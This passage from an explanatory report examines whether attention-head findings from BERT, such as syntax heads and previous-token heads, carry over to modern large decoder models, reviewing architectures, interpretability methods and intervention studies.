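# Do interpretability findings from small encoder models hold in frontier decoder models?

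## Small encoders, frontier decoders and what it means for a finding to hold

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the early work on language models focused on BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT outperformed earlier systems on many language tasks, it ran on ordinary hardware, and anyone could download its weights (the numbers a network learns in training). From 2019 onwards, researchers described its internal units, or attention heads, almost one by one. Some heads link a verb to its object. Others pick out the previous word, whatever it is, or put most of their attention on a separator mark that carries almost no information. ChatGPT and Claude are a different type of model from BERT. In small models of that type, researchers found heads that continue a repeated passage by copying it.

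People now cite these results as facts about language models in general. But the most capable models of 2026 are thousands of times larger than BERT, they process text differently, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most of them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argued that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a result about one model extends to another. An experimenter studies a single model instance, which Trott defines by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, but usually makes a claim about a wider population of models. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of that population would look like. The available models are not a representative sample, since companies and research groups built them for their own purposes.

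### What an attention head computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. BERT and nearly all its successors are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, so a later layer can use what any earlier layer added.

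The attention part consists of several heads that work side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query determines what the token matches, the key determines what matches it, and the value is the information it passes on. In the standard formula,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

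the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one token per row, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales each row so that it sums to 1. A final matrix maps the weighted mix of values back to the width of the residual stream.

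An invented attention head with $d=4$, so that $\sqrt{d}=2$, processes the four tokens "she fed the dog". The query at "the" is (1, 1, 2, 0), and the keys are (0, 0, 0, 3) for "she", (2, 0, 0, 1) for "fed", (0, 0, 1, 0) for "the" and (1, 1, 2, 0) for "dog".

| Token | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight, all tokens visible | Weight, later tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
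| she | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| fed | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| dog | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | 0 |

With all four tokens visible, the exponentials sum to 26.5, and "dog" gets 20.09/26.5, or about 76% of the weight. If the first numbers in the four value vectors are 2, 4, 0 and 10, the first number in the head's output is 0.04 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.76 × 10, or about 8.1. The output at "the" therefore comes mostly from "dog", the noun it belongs to. Calculating the weights for the other three tokens in the same way completes a four-by-four grid called the attention map.

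### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides of it (see the fifth column of the table). This suits its training task. According to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English by restoring hidden words and judging whether the second half of an input followed the first half in the source.

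A decoder learns to predict the next token. The task would be trivial if it had access to that token, so a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The token at position $i$ can then attend to position $j$ only if $j \le i$. The last column of the table applies this mask to the same queries and keys. The weight on "dog" becomes 0, the remaining weights grow because they still have to sum to 1, and the first number in the output falls from 8.1 to 2.0.

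So a head that links "the" forward to its noun cannot exist in a decoder. A head could make the reverse link, from "dog" back to "the", but that is a different computation, because it moves information to the noun and gives the article no information about the words after it. The mask also makes positions unequal, since every token can attend to the first token but no earlier token can attend to the last.

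Developers sometimes use the word "encoder" in a different sense. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a "Causal Encoder–Decoder" whose encoder half prepares keys and values for the decoder half. The model generates text one token at a time, and in BERT-era vocabulary the whole model is a decoder.

### What a current decoder looks like

Clark and colleagues studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 in all. For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen team released the decoder Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in August 2026, with public weights and a published list of its dimensions.

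| | BERT-base | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 110 million | 2.4 trillion, of which 95 billion are active for any one token |
| Layers | 12 | 92 |
| Layers with softmax attention | 12 | 23 |
| Query heads in those layers | 144 | 1,472 |
| Key-value heads per such layer | 12 | 4 |
| Visible tokens | both sides | the current and earlier ones |
| Position information | a learned vector for each position, added at the input | rotary encoding on 64 of 256 dimensions |
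| Feed-forward part | one network per layer | 512 networks per layer, 10 active |

Several of the differences in these rows affect whether an old finding can carry over at all. The dot product in the attention formula ignores word order, so a model needs some other source of position information. BERT adds a vector for each token's position in the sequence to that token's embedding before the first layer. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the rotation's effect on their dot product depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Rotary encoding is common but not universal. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) applies it only in layers with a limited view, and the model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has no position encoding at all.

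The row on key-value heads reflects grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing saves memory, because a decoder has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) gives an example with 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so two query heads share each set. In Qwen's model, 16 query heads share each set. Heads in a group still form their own queries, but they match them against the same keys and pass on the same values, which constrains the circuits they can form.

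This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token through only 10 of the 512 feed-forward networks, called experts. *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses 16 of 896 for each token. Switching off one expert therefore disturbs only the tokens routed to it, which complicates comparisons with BERT, where every token passes through every component.

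The largest difference is in attention. Many models restrict most of their layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), 39 of 48 layers have a window of 128 tokens. A head in such a layer can attend to the previous token but not to a phrase 500 tokens earlier. Other layers use linear attention, which compresses all the tokens so far into a state of fixed size and updates it token by token. Past tokens are then no longer available as separate entries, and the layer computes no softmax attention map to inspect. Such an update can sometimes be rewritten as an equivalent grid of weights, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does for a related design, but its rows need not sum to 1. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen's model use linear attention, as do 69 of the 93 in *Kimi K3*.

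These designs spread quickly. Tan and colleagues classified 58 model releases, counting as hybrid those that combine different kinds of attention or memory. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from the first nine months of 2026. The older findings could still apply to parts of newer models, since all eleven high-performing open-weight models in their comparison kept some way for a token to retrieve information from particular earlier positions. But those positions may not correspond to single tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, so a large attention weight can point to a block of text, whereas in BERT it would point to a word.

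Some of these features are not unique to decoders. The encoder *NeoMME* (2026) also has grouped-query attention and sliding windows, though its windows extend to both sides. Comparing BERT with a decoder from 2026 therefore mixes the effect of the attention mask with the effects of eight years of redesign. If a pattern found in BERT is missing from the decoder, the mask is only one possible cause.

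### Three gaps between the old findings and the frontier

Researchers must close three gaps before they can claim that a result about BERT holds for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

Going from an encoder like BERT to a GPT-style decoder changes the attention mask and the training task. Induction heads, the heads that copy repeated text, were not first found in an encoder. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers first described the circuit behind them in 2021, in a decoder with two layers and no feed-forward parts. Doubts about whether induction heads matter in large models are therefore about size and design, not about the change from encoder to decoder.

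Larger models have many more attention heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-70B, an open decoder from Meta, with 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total. Mistral-Large has 88 layers of 96, or 8,448. A function can then be spread over a group of heads, or have backup heads that take over when one fails. Having more heads also makes search results harder to interpret. If an experimenter scores every head for some pattern and reports the best, a search over 5,120 heads will turn up a better chance match than a search over the 144 in a small encoder, so a high top score is weaker evidence in the larger model unless the experimenter has checked it against a baseline.

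Every method for inspecting a head requires a model's weights or at least its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release these for their leading models, so open models serve as stand-ins. In capability, they are reasonable ones. According to Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3* scores 93.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 92.6 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On HLE-Full, a broader exam, Kimi K3 scores 43.5 without tools and Claude Fable 5 scores 53.3. But similar scores are weak evidence of similar mechanisms, especially when the developers of one model have not disclosed how many layers it has or what kind of attention it uses.

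Trott argues that even if software could find circuits automatically in each new model, researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of all the circuits it found. Outsiders also cannot run such software on closed models, so they would still have to extrapolate from models they can study.

### How researchers examine a head

The easiest method is to read attention maps. An experimenter feeds ordinary text to the model, records the attention weights and looks for regularities. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a ready-made classifier that, for a given word, picks the other word with the most weight. They compared its accuracy with that of a rule such as "always choose the next word". Attention maps don't show how much the weights affect the output, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which attention weights correlated only weakly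 with causal importance.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average and measures how far performance drops. A large drop shows that the model depended on the component, provided the replacement did not itself disrupt the later layers. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may have performed the same function.

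In activation patching the experimenter runs the model on two inputs and copies one component's activations from one run into the other, to see whether the output follows. Let $M_1$ be the score for some answer on the receiving input, $M_2$ the score on the donor input and $M_p$ the score after the copy. The share of the difference that the component carries over is then

$$\frac{M_p-M_1}{M_2-M_1}$$

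so that a score which moves from 2 to 8, where the donor run gives 10, corresponds to 0.75.

### When a finding holds

Trott proposed five axes along which components of different models can correspond. Two components correspond functionally if they do the same job, developmentally if they appear at a similar point in training, such as after two billion tokens, and positionally if they sit at a similar depth. They correspond relationally if they have similar connections to other components. An induction head, for example, depends on an earlier head that has recorded which token came before. They correspond configurationally if they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations. Trott regards function as the minimal standard and the other axes as further evidence about how alike two mechanisms are.

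Applied to the findings from small models, these axes yield three tests, and the findings call for a fourth.

Attention maps can show whether a pattern exists in the other model, and most claims of replication rest on this evidence. It does not establish a match on Trott's functional axis, because two heads with the same attention pattern may pass on different information or have no effect on the output. Trott states that attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence of function.

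The positional and developmental axes cover whether the structure behind a finding sits in a similar place in both models and forms at a similar time in training. Place has to mean relative depth, such as "halfway up the stack", because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and 92 layers do not line up with 12. Comparing times requires copies of the model saved during training, which few developers release. The open model families Pythia and OLMo 2 are exceptions. A finding can fail this test and still hold in the sense that matters most. In Trott's experiment on small Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token were far more consistent across models in when they formed than in where.

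Only an intervention can show whether a component has the same causal role in both models. A circuit is a set of components that work together. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it alone reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model runs on activations from an altered input. Causal role includes the functional axis in its full sense, and also the relational axis, because a head's role depends on which components feed into it and which use its output.

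This report does not test the configurational axis separately. That axis is close to what Barez and colleagues call strong universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models converge on the same internal representations. They find less support for it than for weak universality, in which only the algorithms recur. None of the findings from BERT depends on strong universality. For example, a head that tracks the previous word is a previous-word head even if another model stores the result in a different direction.

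The added test is whether the component accounts for as much of the behaviour in the large model as in the small one. Trott has no axis for this. The nearest equivalent is what Barez and colleagues call completeness, which is how much of a behaviour the identified components explain. Suppose that removing a group of heads from a small model cuts its accuracy on some task from 80% to 40%, while removing the matching group from a large model cuts it from 90% to 81%. The heads exist in both models and push the output the same way, but the small model loses half its accuracy and the large one loses a tenth. This difference is often what matters most for safety, because someone who monitors or removes a component needs to know how much of the behaviour depends on it. Circuits seldom explain all of a behaviour, even in the model where researchers found them. Barez and colleagues put the usual range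 at 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

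## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

A syntax head is an attention head whose strongest attention links words that stand in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Syntax heads are among the best-known findings from BERT, but few researchers have looked for them in both an encoder and a decoder. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of grammatical knowledge in transformers. BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results, and only 13% of the studies examined both types of model. The comparison between encoders and decoders rests on a handful of papers, so how each paper scores a head matters a good deal.

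### Scoring a head against a parsed sentence

In a dependency parse, every word in a sentence except the root (usually the main verb) has a parent, which is the word it modifies or completes. Linguists call the parent the "head", which would be easy to confuse with an attention head here. In "The children fed the old dog", the parent of "old" is "dog", because "old" describes the dog. The parent of "dog" is "fed", because the dog is what the children fed.

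Clark and colleagues ran BERT on newspaper sentences with known parses and treated each word's most-attended word as the head's guess at its parent. Where BERT had split a word into several tokens, they added up the attention to its pieces and averaged the attention from them. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which the guess is right, whatever the type of relation. Here is an invented BERT head on the example sentence:

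| Word | Parent | Relation | Most-attended word | Head right? | "Next word" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | children | determiner | children | yes | yes |
| children | fed | subject | The | no | yes |
| the | dog | determiner | dog | yes | no |
| old | dog | adjective | dog | yes | yes |
| dog | fed | object | old | no | no |

The head finds three parents out of five, a UAS of 60%. A rule that always picks the next word, whatever that word is, also finds three, so the head does no better overall. But the head finds the parents of both determiners, while the rule finds only one. Researchers therefore also report accuracy for each relation and compare it with the best fixed-offset rule, such as "the parent is always two words to the left".

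### Specialised heads in BERT, but no parser

No head in BERT-base did well overall. The best reached 34.5 UAS, against 26.3 for the next-word rule. On single relations Clark and colleagues found much higher scores:

| Relation | Example (word → parent) | Best head, % | Best fixed offset, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | up → gave | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | the → dog | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | dog → fed | 86.8 | 40.0 |
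| Possessive | her → dog | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | table → on | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | old → dog | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Compound noun | dog → food | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | children → fed | 58.5 | 45.5 |

Each head's score needs to be compared with the score of the simple rule in the last column. The 70% score on compound nouns is not evidence that the head follows the relation, since always picking the next word does equally well. The direct-object head beats its rule by 47 points. Heads do less well on subjects, and the table somewhat overstates their performance overall, because Clark and colleagues added possessives, verb particles and three other relations specifically because heads do well on them.

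If each head knows a little, a combination might know more. To test this, they trained a classifier that gives every head $k$ two weights, one for each direction of attention:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. This classifier reached 61 UAS. A second version used pretrained word vectors to make the weights depend on the two words, and reached 77. People usually cite this figure, but a small network that used only the word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58, so the attention maps added 19 points. The classifier also learned from parsed text how to combine the heads, so its success doesn't show that BERT combines them the same way.

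Within months, a more sceptical paper, *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019), repeated the single-head test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained for longer on more text. It also found specialised heads. In BERT-large, the best head for objects scored 86.4% and the best for subjects 60.7%, compared with about 40% for fixed offsets on both relations. For adjectives and adverbs, the heads beat the offsets by only a few points.

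They then tried to extract a full parse from a single head, using an algorithm that picked the tree of links with the largest total attention. The trees were barely better than a chain in which each word is linked to its neighbour, even though the algorithm started from the correct root and the chain did not. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021) reports a similar result for grammars that group words into nested phrases. The best BERT head scored 39.47 and a trivial right-branching tree scored 39.46, although some heads were much better than that tree at identifying noun phrases (46% against 25%).

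The tree test only works if attention between grammatically related words always exceeds attention between other words. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) rejects this assumption, because a head may also attend strongly to a word that refers to the same thing or has a similar meaning. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it supports the main point that a single head's attention map is not a parse.

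RoBERTa's best head for objects scored 69.3%, 17 points below BERT-large's. The two models have the same architecture and both attend to words on both sides, so a gap of this size can arise from training alone. A similar gap between an encoder and a decoder might therefore have nothing to do with the causal mask.

### The mask reverses some of the links

A decoder's causal mask rules out many of BERT's heads in their original form. Clark and colleagues listed 14 grammatical relations, and in nearly all of them the attention ran from a word to its parent. For nine of the relations, including subjects, determiners and adjectives, the best fixed-offset rule picks a word to the right. When the parent comes later, a decoder head can attend only from the parent back to the word.

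In "The children fed the old dog", only "dog" can attend to its grammatical parent, "fed", under a causal mask. For the other four links, the parent has to attend to the dependent. But "dog" is linked to "the", "old" and "fed", and it has only one most-attended word. A decoder head could therefore recover at most three of the five links, even if the scorer ignored their direction, whereas a BERT head could recover all five.

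*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) was the first study of this kind on a decoder, GPT-2 small. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention fell between words in any dependency relation, rather than looking for the best head for each relation. They excluded attention to the first token, which took 57% of the total and seemed to carry no information. Attention matched the parses best in the middle layers, where probes of whole layers also recover the most grammatical information.

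Their top-scoring head placed 42% of its attention on grammatical links, but its attention depended less on the words in the sentence than any other head's did. It simply attended to the previous token, which in English text has a 42% chance of having a dependency relation with the current one. Any search for syntax heads will pick up positional heads like this unless the researcher controls for distance.

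McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, applied Clark and colleagues' method to GPT-2 small with two changes. When they scored attention from a parent to its dependent, they asked which word the parent attended to most, where Clark and colleagues had asked which word attended most to the dependent. For GPT-2 they also dropped the cases that would have required a token to attend forwards. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have the same number of heads, so this is about as even a comparison as the literature offers:

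| Relation | BERT-base, % | Its fixed offset, % | GPT-2 small, % | Its fixed offset, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.5 | 39.8 | 81.6 | 40.6 |
| Object of a preposition | 82.0 | 34.7 | 76.6 | 34.6 |
| Subject | 60.9 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 48.7 |

GPT-2 scores five points below BERT on the two kinds of object and six points above it on subjects, so the pattern clearly exists in this decoder. But the two models' subject heads compute different things despite their similar scores. BERT's head attends from the subject to the verb, which gives the noun information about what its referent does, while GPT-2's attends from the verb to the subject, which gives the verb information about who does it.

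### Meaning disturbs these heads

McGee and Blank's main question was whether syntax heads respond to grammar alone. For each relation, they wrote 50 pairs of sentences with the same structure, one plausible and one odd. For example, they paired "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" with "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". The direct object of the odd sentence is clearly "visitor", so a head that tracked only grammar would link "visitor" to "showed" as strongly as it linked "sculpture" to "showed" in the plausible one.

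Attention along the correct link fell significantly for three of four relations in BERT, all but the indirect object, and for all three that McGee and Blank tested in GPT-2. In both models, the direct-object heads even gave more attention to the link with the tempting wrong word than to the link with the true object.

The experiment can't separate plausibility from familiarity. In training text, guides show sculptures far more often than visitors, and the heads may respond to how common a combination is. McGee and Blank suggest testing sentences that are plausible but rare. The effect appeared in both an encoder and a decoder, which makes it one of the few findings about syntax heads that researchers have obtained with the same method in both. Labels such as "subject head" and "object head" therefore describe what a head usually does on ordinary text, and they are less reliable when the content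 is strange.

### From BERT-large to decoders with 8 billion parameters

*Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima et al., 2026) extended the search to larger decoders. It compared BERT-large with GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on a parsed collection of English web text, and reported the score of each model's best head for every relation.

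They also scored two-step paths. In "He sat on the chair", the parent of "chair" is "sat", and the parent of "on" is "chair", so "sat" and "on" are two steps apart in the parse, with no direct relation. Sashida and colleagues noticed heads that linked such pairs, and they write this path as obl+case, after the labels of its two steps. The equivalent for nouns is nmod+case, which links "head" to "of" in "the head of an investment firm".

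| Relation or path | BERT-large | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject → verb | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Preposition → its noun | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| "that", "if" or "to" → its verb | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| "and" or "or" → the item it introduces | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Noun in a prepositional phrase → the noun it modifies | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
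| Relative clause → the noun it modifies | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Two steps: verb and preposition (obl+case) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Two steps: noun and preposition (nmod+case) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

A quick reading of the table suggests that decoders are worse than encoders at single relations and about as good at two-step paths. Sashida and colleagues propose that this is because the words in a two-step path tend to be closer together than those in the corresponding single relation, and a model that predicts the next token may benefit from short links.

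The results differ by relation, though. In the first four rows, the word normally comes before its parent, so a decoder has to make the link in reverse, from parent to word, and all three decoders score well below BERT-large. In the next two rows, the parent comes first, and most of the decoders match or beat BERT-large. This pattern fits an effect of the causal mask better than a general weakness in grammar. An exception is the link from "go" back to "want" in "want to go", which needs no reversal, but BERT-large still scores 0.83 against 0.52 to 0.68 for the decoders.

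The scoring also favours BERT. For BERT-large, a link counts as found if either the word attends most to its parent or the parent attends most to the word. In the decoders, only one of these is possible, because the causal mask stops the earlier word from attending to the later one. The gap is therefore partly an artefact of the scoring, but probably not entirely. BERT-base scores 59% on subjects under the either-direction rule, and it scored 58.5% on a different corpus when Clark and colleagues counted one direction at a time.

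The subject score for GPT-2 XL is more puzzling. It is only 0.37, while McGee and Blank found 66.9% in the much smaller GPT-2. The two papers used different text and annotation schemes, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points. The scoring formulas may explain it. The formula for BERT excludes a word's attention to itself, but the formula for decoders, as written, excludes neither that nor attention to the first token, which absorbs so much attention in GPT-2. If a guess counted as wrong whenever a head attended most to the word itself or to the first token, the decoders' scores would miss many links that their heads do favour among the remaining words.

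The subject scores of three decoders from three developers are also oddly close (0.365, 0.371 and 0.370). We would expect this if the best head in each were simply a previous-word head. The score would then measure how often a subject in this corpus comes directly before its verb, and would be much the same for any model. Sashida and colleagues give no subject scores that exclude neighbouring words, so it is unclear whether this explanation is right.

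They did run that check on the most common two-step paths in the decoders. The table below shows the share of pairs that are direct neighbours, then each decoder's score with all pairs and with neighbours excluded.

| Path | Neighbouring pairs | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and preposition (obl+case) | 48% | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.49 | 0.63 → 0.56 |
| Listed item and "and" (conj+cc) | 42% | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.32 |
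| Noun and preposition (nmod+case) | 85% | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.83 → 0.42 | 0.79 → 0.44 |

Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns persist when neighbouring words are excluded. This is right for the path from verb to preposition, which still scores above the corresponding single relation in all three decoders, but it is hard to defend for the other two paths. The path to "and" now scores below the single relation in every decoder, where before it scored above. The noun-and-preposition path, on which the decoders had looked similar to BERT-large, loses about half its score. Since 85% of those pairs are neighbours, a head that always attended to the previous word would score about 0.85 with neighbours included, which is higher than any of the three decoders. BERT-large was not tested with neighbours excluded, so it is not known whether the similarity would remain.

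The remaining evidence is decent for the claim that decoders with up to 8 billion parameters have heads whose attention follows some grammatical links beyond the neighbouring word. There is very little evidence on how accurate these heads are compared with BERT's. These decoders are small by current standards, and the largest has about a three-hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The method cannot be applied to 69 of that model's 92 layers, because they do not produce the attention maps it needs.

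### The dispute over attention as explanation

All the scores so far describe where the attention goes. Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain what a model does ever since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that they mostly do not. Jain and Wallace studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text token by token in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

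If attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that neither held reliably. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by how strongly the output responded to each word, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For film reviews the average was 0.37. In one review, the model put its weight on "waste" and predicted a negative verdict. Another set of weights favoured "was" and gave practically the same prediction, so the two sets can't both explain it.

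In a much simpler network, which handled each word separately before the attention layer, the agreement for film reviews rose to about 0.65. This is probably because a BiLSTM mixes each word with its neighbours before attention applies, so the attention weight on a position no longer reflects that word alone. The same mixing affects attention in transformers from the second layer on. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) makes the related point that patterns in individual heads give an incomplete picture of a model with many layers and non-linear steps between them.

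Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights that no trained model would produce are not a real alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

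Some of the original tests were uninformative. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the attention weights to be equal for all words, accuracy (F1) on a news task fell from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention for this task, so it is unsurprising that other weights also worked. They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

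One test used the weights in a simple model that processes each word without context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the original weights did carry information about which words matter. The exception among the four datasets was anaemia diagnoses, where the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried to extend the adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce clearly different weights. The original result may hold mainly for easy classification tasks, where a model reduces a long text to one number and many different weightings work.

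Clark and colleagues answered Jain and Wallace by saying that they wanted to learn what BERT had learned, not to explain its predictions. For them, a head that has learned direct objects is a finding even if BERT does not always use it. This is a reasonable defence of their paper, but it gives up the claim that BERT uses what its heads have learned. Anyone who wants to monitor or change a model through its heads needs that claim, and researchers have to intervene on the heads to support it.

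### What happens when researchers interfere with syntax heads

In the review by Graichen and colleagues, only 19% of studies used interventions. Sashida and colleagues did intervene. They ranked the heads of each decoder by their scores for a relation and flattened the top 10%, so that these heads spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens. They left the weight on the first token unchanged, because disturbing it can damage a model for reasons unrelated to grammar. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token and four other tokens are visible, each of the four gets 10%.

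They measured the damage on two tests. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage and requires the wider context. The results for GPT-2 XL, with heads selected for the relation between a verb and a noun in a prepositional phrase, were these:

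| Heads flattened | Loss on BLiMP, points | Loss on LAMBADA, points |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the single relation (obl) | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the two-step path (obl+case) | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. The pattern was similar for most other relations and for the other decoders, with two exceptions. For loosely attached clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", flattening the selected heads did no more harm than flattening random ones. And in Llama 3 8B, flattening the selected heads did only a little more harm on LAMBADA than flattening random ones.

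The results show that the selected heads matter, but they are weaker evidence that the heads matter because of grammar. Almost half of the verb-and-preposition pairs are adjacent words, so selecting heads by that score will include some that attend to the previous word, which are useful for much more than grammar. Random heads don't control for this, because few of them attend to the previous word. A control group with the same typical attention distance as the selected heads would control for it. The much larger drop on LAMBADA than on BLiMP is also consistent with a general disruption of the model, although the two tests are hard to compare because BLiMP offers two choices, so guessing already scores 50%.

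Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a narrower test on GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified four heads in this model that attend from verbs to their subjects. One of them, 4-3, is the subject head that McGee and Blank found. Timkey and Linzen used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is…", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed". If the rest of the network relies on these heads to identify the subject, the model should now give "made" a higher probability than "blooming".

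They express the preference as

$$\sigma = \frac{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{distractor}}}{P_{\text{subject}} - P_{\text{distractor}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "blooming" when "made" is the only alternative. $P_{\text{full}}$ comes from the full sentence, $P_{\text{subject}}$ from "The flower is…" and $P_{\text{distractor}}$ from "The bed is…". A value of 1 means that the model treats the flower as the subject, and 0 that it treats the bed as the subject. To take invented numbers, if the three probabilities are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.10, then $\sigma$ is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94.

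The average was 0.94 for the intact model and fell to 0.72 with the four heads locked onto the wrong noun. So the heads have some influence, but GPT-2 still mostly completed the sentence as if the flower were the subject. Timkey and Linzen also compared the four heads with random sets of four. By the measure based on word pairs, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of simulations, so the difference was not significant. By a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, this happened in 3.5% of simulations, just under the usual 5% threshold.

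Timkey and Linzen's experiment is the most direct test of a syntax head in a decoder so far, and its result counts against the simple account that the subject head finds the subject and the model relies on it. The sample was small, at 48 sentences of one type, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since the heads would never produce such weights by themselves. But if that were the problem, we would expect more disruption, and there was little. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject also reaches the verb by other routes. The losses that Sashida and colleagues measured do not contradict this, because they flattened at least 120 heads at every position in the text, while Timkey and Linzen redirected four heads at one word.

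Another possibility is that the heads mattered more while the model was learning. For BERT there is good evidence of this. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained copies of BERT-base and tracked them throughout. Between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, attention to grammatical neighbours rose abruptly. Shortly afterwards, accuracy on BLiMP began to climb. They then trained further copies with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words:

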